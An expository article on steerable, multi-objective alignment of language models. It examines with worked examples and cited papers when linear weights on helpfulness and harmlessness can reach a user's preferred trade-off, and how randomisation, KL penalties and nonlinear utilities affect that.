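# Can a linear weight vector reach the trade-off a user prefers?

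## What does it mean to pick a trade-off with weights?

A large language model can answer the same question in ways that differ in several qualities. A more detailed reply may be more helpful but also riskier, and a joke may make a reply more pleasant but less informative. Developers usually settle such conflicts once, during training, so every user gets the same compromise. With a steerable model, the user, or a system that infers the user's tastes, sets a number for each quality, say 80% harmlessness and 20% helpfulness, and the model adjusts its answers accordingly. These numbers are called weights, and the list of them is a weight vector. Researchers call building such models multi-objective alignment.

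In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) asked a steerable model which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, elk, bear and others. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added that the user should check local laws and get the proper licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined to answer.

The middle setting produced a middle answer, as most people would expect, but for geometric reasons this isn't guaranteed.

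### Scores, averages and the front

A reward dimension is one scored quality of a response, such as helpfulness. The scores usually come from a reward model, a separate network that developers train on pairs of responses to give a higher score to the one people preferred. Dimensions can be broad or narrow. *MATO* (2026), a paper on personalised alignment, gives "use concise language" as an example of a narrow one. Two reward models give each response two scores, which together form its reward vector.

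A policy is the model seen as a rule: for each prompt it assigns a probability to every possible response. Since prompts vary and the model samples its responses, one judges a policy by its averages. Write r(x, y) for the reward vector of response y to prompt x. The expected reward vector of a policy π is then

J(π) = the average of r(x, y) over prompts x and over responses y sampled from π.

With two dimensions, each policy is a point on a graph whose axes are average helpfulness and average harmlessness. The achievable set is all the points that the allowed policies can produce. Which policies are allowed depends on the case, for example on the size of the network and how much training may change it.

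One of these points dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of achievable points that no other achievable point dominates, so moving from one of them to improve one dimension means doing worse on another. The scores alone don't determine which of two points on the front is better, because one scores higher on helpfulness and the other on harmlessness.

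Only the user can judge which trade-off is best. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from several rewards at once, often assume that each user has a utility function, which gives how much the user values each combination of reward levels. The preferred point is the achievable outcome with the highest utility. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) allows that the function may be implicit in the user's thinking and revealed only when the user chooses. It assumes little about the function's shape except that more of one reward, with no less of any other, makes the user better off. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) concludes that designers who don't know the utility function in advance can train a set of policies that covers the plausible ones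 and let the user choose among them.

Linear scalarization is the simplest way to turn several rewards into one number. It takes the weighted sum

w₁J₁ + w₂J₂, with neither weight negative and w₁ + w₂ = 1.

In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) require the weights to add up to one, partly so that people can read them as percentages. This doesn't limit which responses can win, since multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the winner unchanged. Weighted sums also have an important advantage in training. A trainer can apply the weights to one response at a time, because averaging the weighted scores gives the same result as weighting the average scores.

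A weighted sum captures some users' preferences exactly. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine that yields several minerals, each with a market price per kilo. If the owner cares only about money, the weights are the prices, rescaled to add up to one, and the weighted sum is the owner's utility up to a constant factor. Difficulties arise when the owner also cares about something other than money.

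### The sliding line

On a graph with helpfulness (x) on the horizontal axis and harmlessness (y) on the vertical, for fixed weights w₁ and w₂, all points with the same weighted sum c lie on the line w₁x + w₂y = c, whose slope is −w₁/w₂. Equal weights give a line that falls at 45 degrees. Weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness give a slope of −4, so one unit of helpfulness counts as much as four units of harmlessness.

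A larger c moves the line outward, parallel to itself. Maximising the weighted sum therefore means sliding the line outward as far as it can go while still touching the achievable set, and the last point it touches is the one selected. Jakob and Blume (2014), in *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum*, also describe the search as moving a line towards the border of the feasible region until it becomes a tangent. Changing the weights tilts the line, which may change the last point it touches. The weights control only the tilt, and the shape of the achievable set determines which point is selected at that tilt.

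A supported point is an achievable point that has the highest weighted sum for at least one choice of non-negative weights. Grasmair's *Multicriteria Optimisation, a Primer* (2024) proves that if every weight is positive, a point with the highest weighted sum always lies on the Pareto front. If another achievable point were at least as good on every dimension and better on one, its weighted sum would be higher, which is a contradiction.

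If harmlessness has a weight of zero, the line is vertical and may touch a whole vertical edge of the achievable set. All the points on that edge then tie for first place, even though some are less harmless than others and no more helpful. A user who sets a quality's weight to zero may mean "I care about this less than the rest", but a zero weight means that quality has no effect on the score, however bad it is.

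The reverse statement, that every point on the front wins for some weights, is false in general. It holds when the front is convex, meaning that it bulges outward so that no point on it lies below a straight line joining two achievable points. A line with the right tilt can then touch any point on the front. If the front has a dent, the line can touch the points on either side of the dent but not those inside it, whatever its tilt. Jakob and Blume draw a front of this kind, with a stretch between two points that no weights can obtain, and call this a "serious drawback" of the method.

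### Three responses, one of them out of reach

A made-up case with three points is enough to show the problem. Someone asks a model which common medicines are dangerous to take together, and the model has three possible responses. Response A is a full list with doses and no cautions. Response C is a refusal. Response B names the main combinations in general terms and sends the user to a pharmacist for the details. The reward models score helpfulness first and harmlessness second:

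A = (10, 0), B = (4, 4), C = (0, 10).

For now the model must pick one of the three, so the achievable set is just these points. B, which scores 4 on both objectives, is Pareto-optimal because A is more helpful but scores 0 on harmlessness, and C is more harmless but scores 0 on helpfulness. Many users would prefer B. For example, a user whose utility is the product of the two scores values B at 16 and both A and C at 0.

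| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 9 | 4 | 1 | A |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | A |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | A and C tie |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | C |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 1 | 4 | 9 | C |

B doesn't win in any row, and adding rows for weights in between wouldn't change that. B's weighted sum is 4w₁ + 4w₂, which is always 4 because the weights add up to one. A scores 10w₁ and C scores 10w₂. At least one of the two weights is 0.5 or more, so the better of A and C scores at least 5, which is at least one point more than B.

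In the middle of the table, where the weight on helpfulness is strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, A and C both score above 4, and B, the balanced answer, comes last. A user who wants a balanced answer would naturally start with balanced weights, which fall in this range.

*On supportedness-promoting image space transformations in multiobjective optimization* (Neussel and Stein, 2026) uses a theorem that gives a general test for this. The paper minimises costs, so the signs are reversed here. A point is unsupported exactly when some weighted average of other points on the front beats it on every dimension, given a mild condition that any finite set meets. The midpoint of A and C is (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both dimensions. A model that tossed a coin between A and C would also average (5, 5), which raises the question of whether such mixing makes up for what the weights can't reach.

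Roijers and colleagues give a similar example in their survey. The owner of some mining equipment can send it to a site with only the first mineral, a site with only the second, or a site with both but less in total. The owner prefers the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. But if the mixed site is poor enough, no mineral prices would make it the best choice. Roijers and colleagues conclude that the owner's utility function is not a weighted sum, rather than that the owner is confused.

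The same problem can occur with many more than three options. In *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, Frommann (2026) tried 99 weights, from 0.01 to 0.99, on a smooth, continuous front with a dent in it, represented by 10,001 points. Every weight selected an endpoint of the front. Lower scores are better here, and the balanced compromise scores about 0.562 on each criterion, while each endpoint scores 0 on one and 1 on the other. With equal weights, the weighted sum is therefore about 0.562 for the compromise and 0.5 for either endpoint.

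Trained agents can show something similar. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a toy task in which a fisherman can either fish or gather wood. They used the weighted sum of the two rewards, with weight settings from 0.1 to 0.9, and one reward dominated the solutions. This may not come from a dent in the front, because a learner would also favor the endpoints if the front were perfectly straight. All points on a straight front tie at one setting of the weights, and an endpoint scores highest at every other setting. In either case, a user who wants some fish and some wood would have trouble getting that mix by adjusting the weights.

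### How a language model comes to follow weights

The argument so far applies to any procedure that maximises a weighted sum. Whether it applies to a given language model depends on how its developers used the weights, and there are four main approaches.

The most direct method is to train one model per weight vector. The trainer fixes the weights, adds up the weighted rewards and runs ordinary reinforcement learning on the total. Lee and colleagues needed eleven runs to cover eleven settings of harmlessness against helpfulness this way, which took about 102 hours of GPU time for a fairly small model. The number of settings grows quickly as one adds dimensions, so this method is impractical for giving the public fine control over the trade-off.

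Training a single model that reads the weights takes less compute. Gupta and colleagues put a short system instruction before the prompt that lists each reward's name and weight. At each training step they draw random weights, rounded to one decimal place, write them into the instruction and sample two responses. The reward models score both, and the update makes the response with the higher weighted sum more likely. Lee and colleagues use plainer wording, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and concentrate training on the weights where the current model does worst. Training their single model took about 9 GPU hours. He and colleagues also put the numbers in the prompt, but they add a penalty that pulls the scores towards the stated proportions, so their method is no longer a pure weighted sum.

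In merging, the developer trains one specialist model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then averages their parameters in the proportions the user asks for. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, each parameter of the merged model is 0.7 times the first specialist's value plus 0.3 times the second's. This works only if the specialists share an architecture and a starting point, and it relies on the averaged parameters producing behaviour between that of the two specialists.

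The remaining approach leaves all the models unchanged and combines them during decoding, when a model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. One version mixes the specialists' probabilities for the next token according to the weights, which requires running every specialist at every step. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) describes another version, with one frozen base model and a reward model for each quality. The reward models score the partial text as it grows, and the user's weights control how strongly each score shifts the choice of the next token.

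The sliding line applies directly to the first two approaches, at least where training rewards only the weighted sum. Lee and colleagues state that training one model per weight vector gives supported points. Given the three medicine responses, a perfectly trained model of either kind would output A or C at every setting, and never B.

Merging and decoding are less clear-cut because, as Lee and colleagues point out, their intermediate trade-offs come from a combination rule and are not themselves optimised. A merged model might land in a dent in the front that no weighted sum would select, or well short of the front, and the user's weights don't determine which. Even so, evaluators commonly grade these methods by the weighted sum they achieve at the requested weights, so a merged model that improved its score would move towards the supported points.

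Imperfect training makes all four harder to interpret. The cautious hunting answer at equal weights may have been a supported point, with good enough scores on both dimensions to get the highest weighted total. It may also have come from a model that hadn't fully maximised what its trainers asked for, and one sensible answer in the middle isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

### Two separate questions

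Whether there is a weight vector that reaches the user's preferred point depends on the achievable set and the user's utility function, not on how skillfully the user adjusts the weights. With B at (4, 4), there is no such vector.

Even when some weights would select the answer a user prefers, the user, or a system acting for the user, may not be able to find them. If B's scores rise to (5.1, 5.1), B becomes a supported point, but it wins only while the weight on helpfulness is between 0.49 and 0.51. At 0.52 the user gets A, the full list with no cautions. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) describes how changing the weight moves the result along the front at an uneven rate, so that a small change can move it far in one place and barely at all in another. The paper also distinguishes users who must state their preferences before the optimisation from users who choose after seeing a range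 of results. The first group has the harder job. Roijers and colleagues observe that setting weights means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. For example, a user who would immediately pick B when shown all three answers may have no idea which weight would produce it.

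## When can some weight vector reach every point on the front?

Response B, the general answer that sends the user to a pharmacist, never has the highest weighted score, whatever the weights. But a language model samples its responses, so it can give the full list (A) half the time and refuse (C) the other half. Its average scores are then (5, 5), which beat B's (4, 4). If the model may randomise and the user judges it by its averages, B isn't on the Pareto front, so it isn't a mistake for a method never to select B.

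The coin can be biased. If a model gives the full list with probability q and otherwise refuses, its average is (10q, 10 − 10q). As q goes from 0 to 1, this average moves along the straight line from C to A. At equal weights, every point on that line has a weighted sum of 5, which no other policy can exceed, so every point is supported and the front no longer has a dent between A and C.

### Why mixing removes dents in general

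A developer can combine two policies, π₁ and π₂, into a third that behaves like π₁ with probability q and like π₂ otherwise. Its expected reward vector is qJ(π₁) + (1 − q)J(π₂), because an average over responses depends linearly on their probabilities. The achievable set therefore contains the line segment between any two of its points, which makes it convex.

It follows that every Pareto-optimal average is a supported point. Grand-Clément (2026) proves this with a separating line in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. If a point P is Pareto-optimal, none of the points that beat it on every dimension are achievable. On a graph, those points fill a quadrant with its corner at P. The quadrant and the achievable set are both convex and don't overlap, so a standard theorem guarantees that a straight line (in more dimensions, a flat plane) can separate them. This line passes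 through P. It can't slope upwards, since it would then cut into the quadrant, so neither of the weights that describe it is negative. For those weights, P has the highest weighted sum of any achievable point.

A language model chooses one token at a time, though, and averaging two models' next-token probabilities in fixed proportions gives a different result from tossing a coin between the models. Grand-Clément shows how a policy that depends on the whole history can reproduce the coin toss exactly. At each step it averages the two policies' probabilities, weighting each policy in proportion to how likely it was to produce the history so far. If an answer has begun with an apology, the refusing model almost certainly produced it, so the mixture follows that model almost exactly from then on. A language model's next-token probabilities depend on all the preceding text, so in principle it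 can behave like this.

Roijers and colleagues study which policies a designer needs to serve users with different tastes. They define a convex coverage set as a set of policies that contains, for every weight vector, at least one policy with the highest weighted sum. Such a set is enough if every user's utility is a weighted sum, or if the agent may randomise, even when users' utilities are nonlinear functions of the averages. The designer needs to cover the full Pareto front only when utility may be nonlinear and the agent cannot randomise. They call this surprising, given how much of the field aims at the Pareto front.

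They first prove that mixing neighbouring policies from the coverage set produces every point on the surface between them. They then prove that no policy can lie above that surface. Such a policy would have a higher weighted sum than every policy in the coverage set for some weights, but the coverage set contains a best policy for every choice of weights. In one of their examples, an agent repeatedly chooses among three actions worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Always taking the third action earns 1 of each reward per step, while choosing between the other two with equal probability earns 1.5 of each on average.

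Varying the weights finds the policies at the corners of the front, and mixing those policies produces the points in between. A developer who relies on this result therefore has to build a mixing step, which a steerable model controlled only by weights doesn't have.

### Agents that can't remember the coin toss

To follow a mixture of this kind, the agent tosses a coin once, at the start, and has to remember the result. Many reinforcement learning agents can't do this because they use stationary policies, which choose each action from the current state alone. It's less obvious that mixing works for these policies.

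Suppose an agent in a forest can either stay at each step, which earns one unit of wood, or go home, which ends the task and earns 10 units of rest. A reward loses a tenth of its value for every step of delay. An agent that always stays gets (10, 0), with wood first, and one that goes home at once gets (0, 10). An agent that tosses a fair coin at the start, remembers the result and follows it throughout averages (5, 5). An agent without memory has to toss again at every step, and with a fair coin it averages about (0.91, 9.09) because it soon goes home. To average (5, 5), it needs a coin that sends it home with probability 1/11 at each step.

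There is always such a coin, as Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove for any problem with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards. One of their two proofs goes like this:

1. For each policy, count how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These counts are the policy's occupancy measure. The agent that always stays has a count of 10 for staying, and the agent that leaves at once has a count of 1 for going home.
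2. The policy's total reward on each dimension is the sum of the counts times the rewards, so it depends linearly on the counts.
3. The counts of all stationary policies form a convex set, which Kallenberg proved in 1983. If one averages the counts of two stationary policies, a third stationary policy has exactly those average counts. To find it, take each action in proportion to its averaged count in that state. In the forest the averaged counts are 5 for staying and 0.5 for going home, which gives the probability of 0.5/5.5 = 1/11.
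4. By step 2, the third policy's rewards are the average of the other two policies' rewards. The achievable set is therefore convex.

This is their Proposition 3, and Proposition 4 is the consequence for weights. Strictly positive weights select Pareto-optimal policies for any achievable set. Here, every Pareto-optimal policy also has the highest weighted sum for some non-negative weights that aren't all zero.

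Lu and colleagues present this as correcting a mistaken belief that researchers had held for more than a decade, that the achievable sets of stationary policies were irregular in shape. They write that this belief was the main reason for thinking that weighted sums would miss part of the front. They list the survey by Roijers and colleagues among the works that express this belief, which seems a little harsh, since the survey reports a 1999 proof by Wakuta that stationary randomisation is enough. The belief does hold for deterministic policies, the kind that most reinforcement learning algorithms favour. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, give an example in which weighted sums miss Pareto-optimal choices when policies must be deterministic, much as they miss B.

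Proposition 4 leaves open the possibility that some Pareto-optimal policy might maximize the weighted sum only when one of the weights is zero. Qiu and colleagues rule this out for tasks of fixed length. They show that the achievable set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, and that strictly positive weights therefore recover all the Pareto-optimal policies and no others. The same should hold for a language model that may use any distribution over responses. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, each prompt has finitely many possible responses, so the achievable set for a finite list of prompts is also a polytope. A user who judges by averages then never has to set a quality's weight to zero to reach a point on the front.

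These proofs also assume that all the rewards come from one environment. That assumption would fail if a developer measured helpfulness with one set of simulated users and harmlessness with another, so that the same reply led to different follow-up questions. Grand-Clément shows that the expected returns achievable by stationary policies may then not form a convex set, while those achievable by policies that use the whole history still do.

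"Reaching" a point is meant in a fairly weak sense here, since the point only has to tie for best. At equal weights, A, C and every mixture of the two tie, so (5, 5) is among the best points, but nothing makes the training procedure pick it over the others. Lu and colleagues point out that almost all other weights select corners.

### Deriving the weights from requested levels

Developers usually add a penalty for moving the tuned model away from its reference model, the model as it was before this training. Training then maximises the weighted sum of rewards minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. This divergence is the average of log(p/p₀) over the tuned model's responses, where p is the probability that the tuned model gives a response and p₀ is the probability that the reference model gives it. The penalty also breaks ties between policies with the same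 weighted reward, because they generally differ in their divergence from the reference.

Wang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *MAP*, start from the other end. Their user states a minimum average level c for each reward and says nothing about weights. The method looks for the model closest to the reference that meets all the levels:

minimise KL(p ‖ p₀), subject to: the average of rᵢ is at least cᵢ, for every reward i.

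To solve this, one attaches a multiplier λᵢ, which can't be negative, to each requirement. For a single prompt, setting the derivative with respect to p(y) to zero gives

log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + 1 + η − λ·r(y) = 0,

where λ·r is short for λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + … and η is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives

p(y|x) = p₀(y|x) · exp(λ·r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the total one. The tuned model takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards responses with a high weighted sum. This is perhaps the best argument for linear weights on language models, because nobody put a weighted sum into the problem. It came out of asking for average levels at the least possible distance from the reference.

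The levels c determine the multipliers, which are the values of λ that maximise λ·c − log Z(λ). The slope of this expression in λᵢ is cᵢ minus the tilted model's current average on reward i. If the model falls short of the level, gradient ascent raises λᵢ until the model meets it. If the model exceeds the level even at λᵢ = 0, λᵢ stays at zero. The expression is concave, so the ascent can't get stuck at a lower local maximum, but it never converges if no model can meet the levels. Wang and colleagues use this failure to converge to detect impossible requests, and they need only about 2,000 sample responses from the reference model.

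The proof of the formula for λ covers only a single prompt. With many prompts, the logarithm of Z should be taken for each prompt and then averaged. The general formula instead averages Z across prompts before taking the logarithm, which amounts to letting the model shift towards prompts where high scores are easy to get.

Suppose the reference model gives each of the three medicine responses a third of the time, so its average is about (4.67, 4.67), and the user asks for an average of at least 4.9 on both dimensions. The solution is λ = (0.75, 0.75), and the tilted model gives A 45% of the time, B 10% and C 45%. Its average on each dimension is 0.45 × 10 + 0.10 × 4 = 4.9.

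### The dial that percentages leave out

Training on ordinary weights w with penalty strength β gives p₀ · exp(w·r/β), up to the constant, so these multipliers are λ = w/β. When the weights add up to one, the multipliers add up to 1/β rather than one. The proportions of λ set the trade-off between the qualities, and its overall size determines how far the model may move from the reference to improve any of them.

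In the medicine example, equal weights give quite different models depending on β:

| β | λ on each quality | Share of A, B, C | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 35%, 29%, 35% | (4.71, 4.71) |
| 1 | 0.5 | 42%, 16%, 42% | (4.84, 4.84) |
| 0.66 | 0.75 | 45%, 10%, 45% | (4.90, 4.90) |
| 0.1 | 5 | 50%, 0%, 50% | (5.00, 5.00) |

If a developer fixes β at 1, the user can adjust only the percentages. With two qualities, the results then lie on a single curve that doesn't include (4.9, 4.9). No choice of percentages reaches that point, although a model that achieves it exists.

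The experiments of Wang and colleagues suggest that the total size of the weights matters in practice, as well as their proportions. They set targets for higher humour, helpfulness and harmlessness in a small model, OPT-1.3B, at the 50th, 60th and then 70th percentile of its original scores, while holding three measures of text quality steady. The multiplier on humour was 2.53, 6.30 and 12.77. Humour's share of the total weight hardly changed, at 80%, 77% and 80%, while the total rose from about 3.2 to 8.1 to 16.0. On a control that shows only percentages, with β fixed, these three requests would be nearly the same setting.

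We can treat the KL penalty as one more quality, closeness to the reference, with β as its weight. The convexity argument still applies, because a mixture of two models is never further from the reference than the two are on average. Every level that is Pareto-optimal within some limit on the KL distance is therefore a supported point of the problem with this added quality, but reaching it may require the right β as well as the right weights.

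### Two corrections to the theorems

Wang and colleagues state their Theorem 3 too broadly when they write that non-negative combinations of the individual rewards produce the same set of average levels as all possible reward functions. A developer could write a reward function that gives a positive score to response B and zero to everything else. With a small β, the tuned model would give B almost every time and average close to (4, 4), which is below the reference model's (4.67, 4.67) on both dimensions. Non-negative weights can't lower both levels. The reference model has a KL distance of zero, so a model that maximises the weighted sum minus the penalty must have a weighted sum at least as high as the reference's, which is impossible if both levels fall. This is consistent with another of their results, that when every target is at or below the reference model's level, all the multipliers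 are zero and the model doesn't change.

Non-negative weights prevent all the weighted qualities from falling at once, but a single quality can still fall. When helpfulness was the only target, sampling from the tilted distribution raised the average helpfulness score from −1.47 to −0.75 and lowered harmlessness from 0.25 to −0.35.

The theorem is sound when restricted to Pareto-optimal levels, which no model at the same KL distance or closer can improve on. Points on the outermost front, such as (5, 5), may be reachable only in the limit as λ goes to infinity, because at any finite λ the model still occasionally gives B. The restriction doesn't matter to a user who cares only about averages, but it excludes the point wanted by a user who wants B every time.

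The other correction is to a sign in Theorem 4, which describes how the multipliers λ change when the user changes the levels c. The main text gives dλ/dc as −V⁻¹, where V is the covariance matrix of the rewards under the tilted model, but it should be V⁻¹. When the requirements hold exactly, c equals the tilted model's average reward. Differentiating that average with respect to λ gives V, so dc/dλ = V and dλ/dc = V⁻¹. The derivation in the paper's appendix also gives V⁻¹, and the positive sign makes sense because a user who asks for more humour should end up with more weight on humour.

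The matrix also shows why the weights are awkward to set by hand. In the medicine example, helpfulness and harmlessness are strongly opposed, with a covariance of about −22.4 and variances of about 22.6. Raising helpfulness from 4.90 to 4.91 while keeping harmlessness at 4.90 requires increasing both multipliers by about 0.028. Increasing only the one on helpfulness would lower harmlessness.

### What the result takes for granted

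The proofs assume the model can produce any distribution over responses. A real network has a limited size, so it may not be able to, and averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their distributions. A developer can average the distributions by choosing between the two networks at random for each prompt, but this requires running both. For a single network, researchers have to measure whether the front is convex.

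Randomness can also disappear after training. If the developer sets the model to always produce its most likely response, the policy becomes deterministic, and the front for any single prompt has a dent again. Averaged over many prompts, the dent mostly closes, because the model can give the full list on some and refuse on others. With 100 prompts like the one about medicines, a deterministic model could average (5, 5) by answering 50 and refusing 50. Whether a user got the list or the refusal would then depend on how they phrased the question.

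Exact optimisation is a strong assumption. Wang and colleagues used the same multipliers in two ways. They drew several responses from the original model and picked among them with the tilted probabilities, and they also fine-tuned the model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For the three requests above, picking among samples raised helpfulness from −1.47 to −1.38, −1.33 and −1.29. Fine-tuning lowered it to −1.80, −2.26 and −2.28, although all three requests were for an increase. Because the multipliers were the same, the difference must come from how well each procedure approximated the tilted model. A theorem that some weights reach a point is therefore of limited use if training with those weights produces a model at a different point.

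Everything here concerns averages. Roijers and colleagues note that tossing a coin to decide a patient's treatment may be inappropriate or even unethical. Someone asking which medicines are dangerous to take together might have a similar objection to a model that averages (5, 5) but never gives them answer B.

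## Which weights belong to a user whose utility is not linear?

When a user judges a randomising model by its averages, some weight vector reaches the point the user prefers, even if the user's utility is not linear. Many users probably have nonlinear utilities, because a given gain in harmlessness matters more in a model that often gives dangerous answers than in one that almost never does. A utility with such diminishing gains is typically concave, meaning that along any straight line on the graph, each equal step adds no more utility than the one before.

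The weights for such a user come from the gradient of the utility, which lists how fast the utility rises as each average score rises. Let P be the preferred point and Q any other achievable point. Because the achievable set is convex, a small step from P straight towards Q is also achievable. That step can't raise the utility, since P already has the highest. For a small enough step, the change in utility is approximately a weighted sum of the changes in the scores, with the gradient as the weights. It follows that

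∇u(P) · (Q − P) ≤ 0.

With the gradient at P as the weights, then, no achievable point has a higher weighted sum than P.

This argument needs the utility to be smooth, but it doesn't have to be concave. If it is concave, the converse also holds. When the gradient at some point gives weights that select that same point, no other achievable point has a higher utility, because a concave utility never rises above its tangent.

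### One user on several fronts

Suppose a user's utility is 0.8 log r₁ + 0.2 log r₂, where r₁ is average helpfulness and r₂ is average harmlessness. For this user, a 1% gain in helpfulness makes up for a 4% loss in harmlessness. Suppose also that the front is the quarter circle r₁² + r₂² = 1.

The gradient is (0.8/r₁, 0.2/r₂). It must be perpendicular to the front at the preferred point, and the perpendicular to a circle centred on the origin at (r₁, r₂) has direction (r₁, r₂). So 0.8/r₁ = k·r₁ and 0.2/r₂ = k·r₂ for some number k, which gives r₁² = 0.8/k and r₂² = 0.2/k. Since r₁² + r₂² = 1, k = 1 and the preferred point is (0.894, 0.447). The gradient there is also (0.894, 0.447), and rescaling it to add up to one gives weights of about 0.67 and 0.33.

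A user who knows that helpfulness counts for 0.8 and harmlessness for 0.2 would naturally enter those numbers as the weights. On this front, those weights select (0.970, 0.243), where the utility is −0.308, compared with −0.250 at the user's preferred point. The user would be just as happy with a model that scored 5.6% below the preferred point on both qualities.

The right weights change with the front, although the user's tastes stay the same:

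| Front | Preferred point | Supporting weights | Result of entering 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter circle | (0.894, 0.447) | 0.67, 0.33 | (0.970, 0.243) |
| Straight line, r₁ + r₂ = 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.5, 0.5 | (1, 0) |
| Quarter circle stretched to twice the helpfulness | (1.789, 0.447) | 0.5, 0.5 | (1.985, 0.124) |

On the straight front, entering weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives a model with no harmlessness, the worst possible result for this user because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The correct weights of 0.5 and 0.5 don't select the user's preferred point either, because every point on that front then has the same weighted score.

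The ratio of the supporting weights is 4r₂/r₁, which is the user's marginal rate of substitution. *Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods* (Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev, 2016) defines this rate as the loss in one objective that compensates for a very small gain in another. The ratio equals 4, matching the weights of 0.8 and 0.2, only where the two average scores are equal.

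The stretched front could represent a new version of the model that is twice as helpful at every level of harmlessness. The user wants to keep harmlessness at 0.447 and gain only helpfulness. If the system keeps the old weights of 0.67 and 0.33, the new model averages 1.940 for helpfulness and 0.243 for harmlessness, so harmlessness falls by almost half. Old weights can also stop suiting the user when the prompts change. Cooking questions and medicine questions have different fronts, so weights that suit a user for one may not suit them for the other.

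### What a linear model learns from choices

A system that infers a user's tastes often has only the user's choices as evidence. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) takes a common approach. It models the user's reward as a weighted sum of known features of each output, assumes that the user usually chooses the option with the higher reward, and estimates the weights from those choices.

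Suppose such a system shows this user pairs of outcomes in which both scores are close to 0.5. It will find weights of about 0.8 and 0.2, which predict choices in that region well but wrongly predict that the user prefers (0.970, 0.243) to (0.894, 0.447). If the pairs all lie near (0.9, 0.1) instead, the fitted weights will be about 0.31 and 0.69, and harmlessness will seem more than twice as important as helpfulness, even though the user has answered consistently in both cases.

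*Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) proves that this kind of reversal can happen in general. When preferences aren't linear and the sample is unbalanced, a linear fit can put two criteria in the wrong order of importance. The paper also shows how rigid linear models are. If someone rates scores of (1, 2) above (2, 1), a linear model must give the second criterion more weight, so it must also rate (2, 3) above (3, 2), even if the person doesn't.

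They compared linear regression with a method of their own that assumes only that a higher score on one criterion never lowers the overall rating. Their method reduced the estimated error in the preference function by up to 69% on Tripadvisor hotel ratings, but this gain was modest compared with the noise in the ratings. A linear model may therefore predict individual ratings nearly as well as a better model while giving misleading weights, which is a problem for a steerable model because it takes the weights as its input.

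*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) notes that the utility has to be linear only in the chosen features, which may be nonlinear functions of the raw attributes. With log r₁ and log r₂ as features, the utility in the example is exactly linear, and its weights are 0.8 and 0.2 on every front. But the developer has to choose the right features, and these weights can't be applied directly to a model that weights r₁ and r₂ themselves. For that model, one would first have to find the preferred point on its front and then calculate the local weights there.

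### Tests of the linear assumption

Several recent papers model each person's values as a linear scalarization, but most can't test whether this holds for real people because their users are simulated. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, use this model for simulated firefighters and for drivers choosing routes through a road network. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, held back half of each agent's comparisons for testing. Their learned model agreed with about 97% of the held-out preferences in a firefighting task and 91% in a driving task. The agents' preferences were generated from linear weights, so the test measures how well the algorithm recovers such weights.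 The paper lists nonlinear and context-dependent value systems as future work.

Recovering the weights can be hard even when a user's utility is linear. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), a paper on image generation, created five synthetic users with known weights on five rewards and estimated those weights from a limited number of pairwise choices. The cosine similarity between the estimated and true weights was 0.99 for one user with concentrated preferences, but only 0.87, an angle of about 30 degrees, for a user who weighted all five rewards equally.

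A study with real people gives better evidence. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people to compare possible results of a heart allocation system. Each result was described by six measures, including the years of life gained per donor heart and the share of patients without a transplant who survive a year on the waiting list. They chose linear utilities partly for practical reasons. They prove that finding the best outcome for arbitrary utilities can require information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. By contrast, their linear method needed about 40 comparisons per person.

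Each person then answered ten more randomly chosen comparisons. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% excluding comparisons the person found too close to call. When the researchers also counted misses of at most 0.1 in utility as correct, the figure rose to 91.2%. For the 13 people who had explained some of their choices in writing, the linear model predicted 82.3% of the answers. The best of several language-model predictors, which also had the explanations, predicted 79.2%.

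Zilberstein and colleagues take this as support for linear utilities, and it suggests that a weighted sum is a decent summary of what these people wanted. But the gap between the two methods is only four answers out of 130, from 13 people who answered ten questions each. The researchers also didn't fit a smooth nonlinear utility, such as a sum of logarithms, so it isn't clear how many of the wrong predictions come from curved preferences and how many from inconsistent answers.

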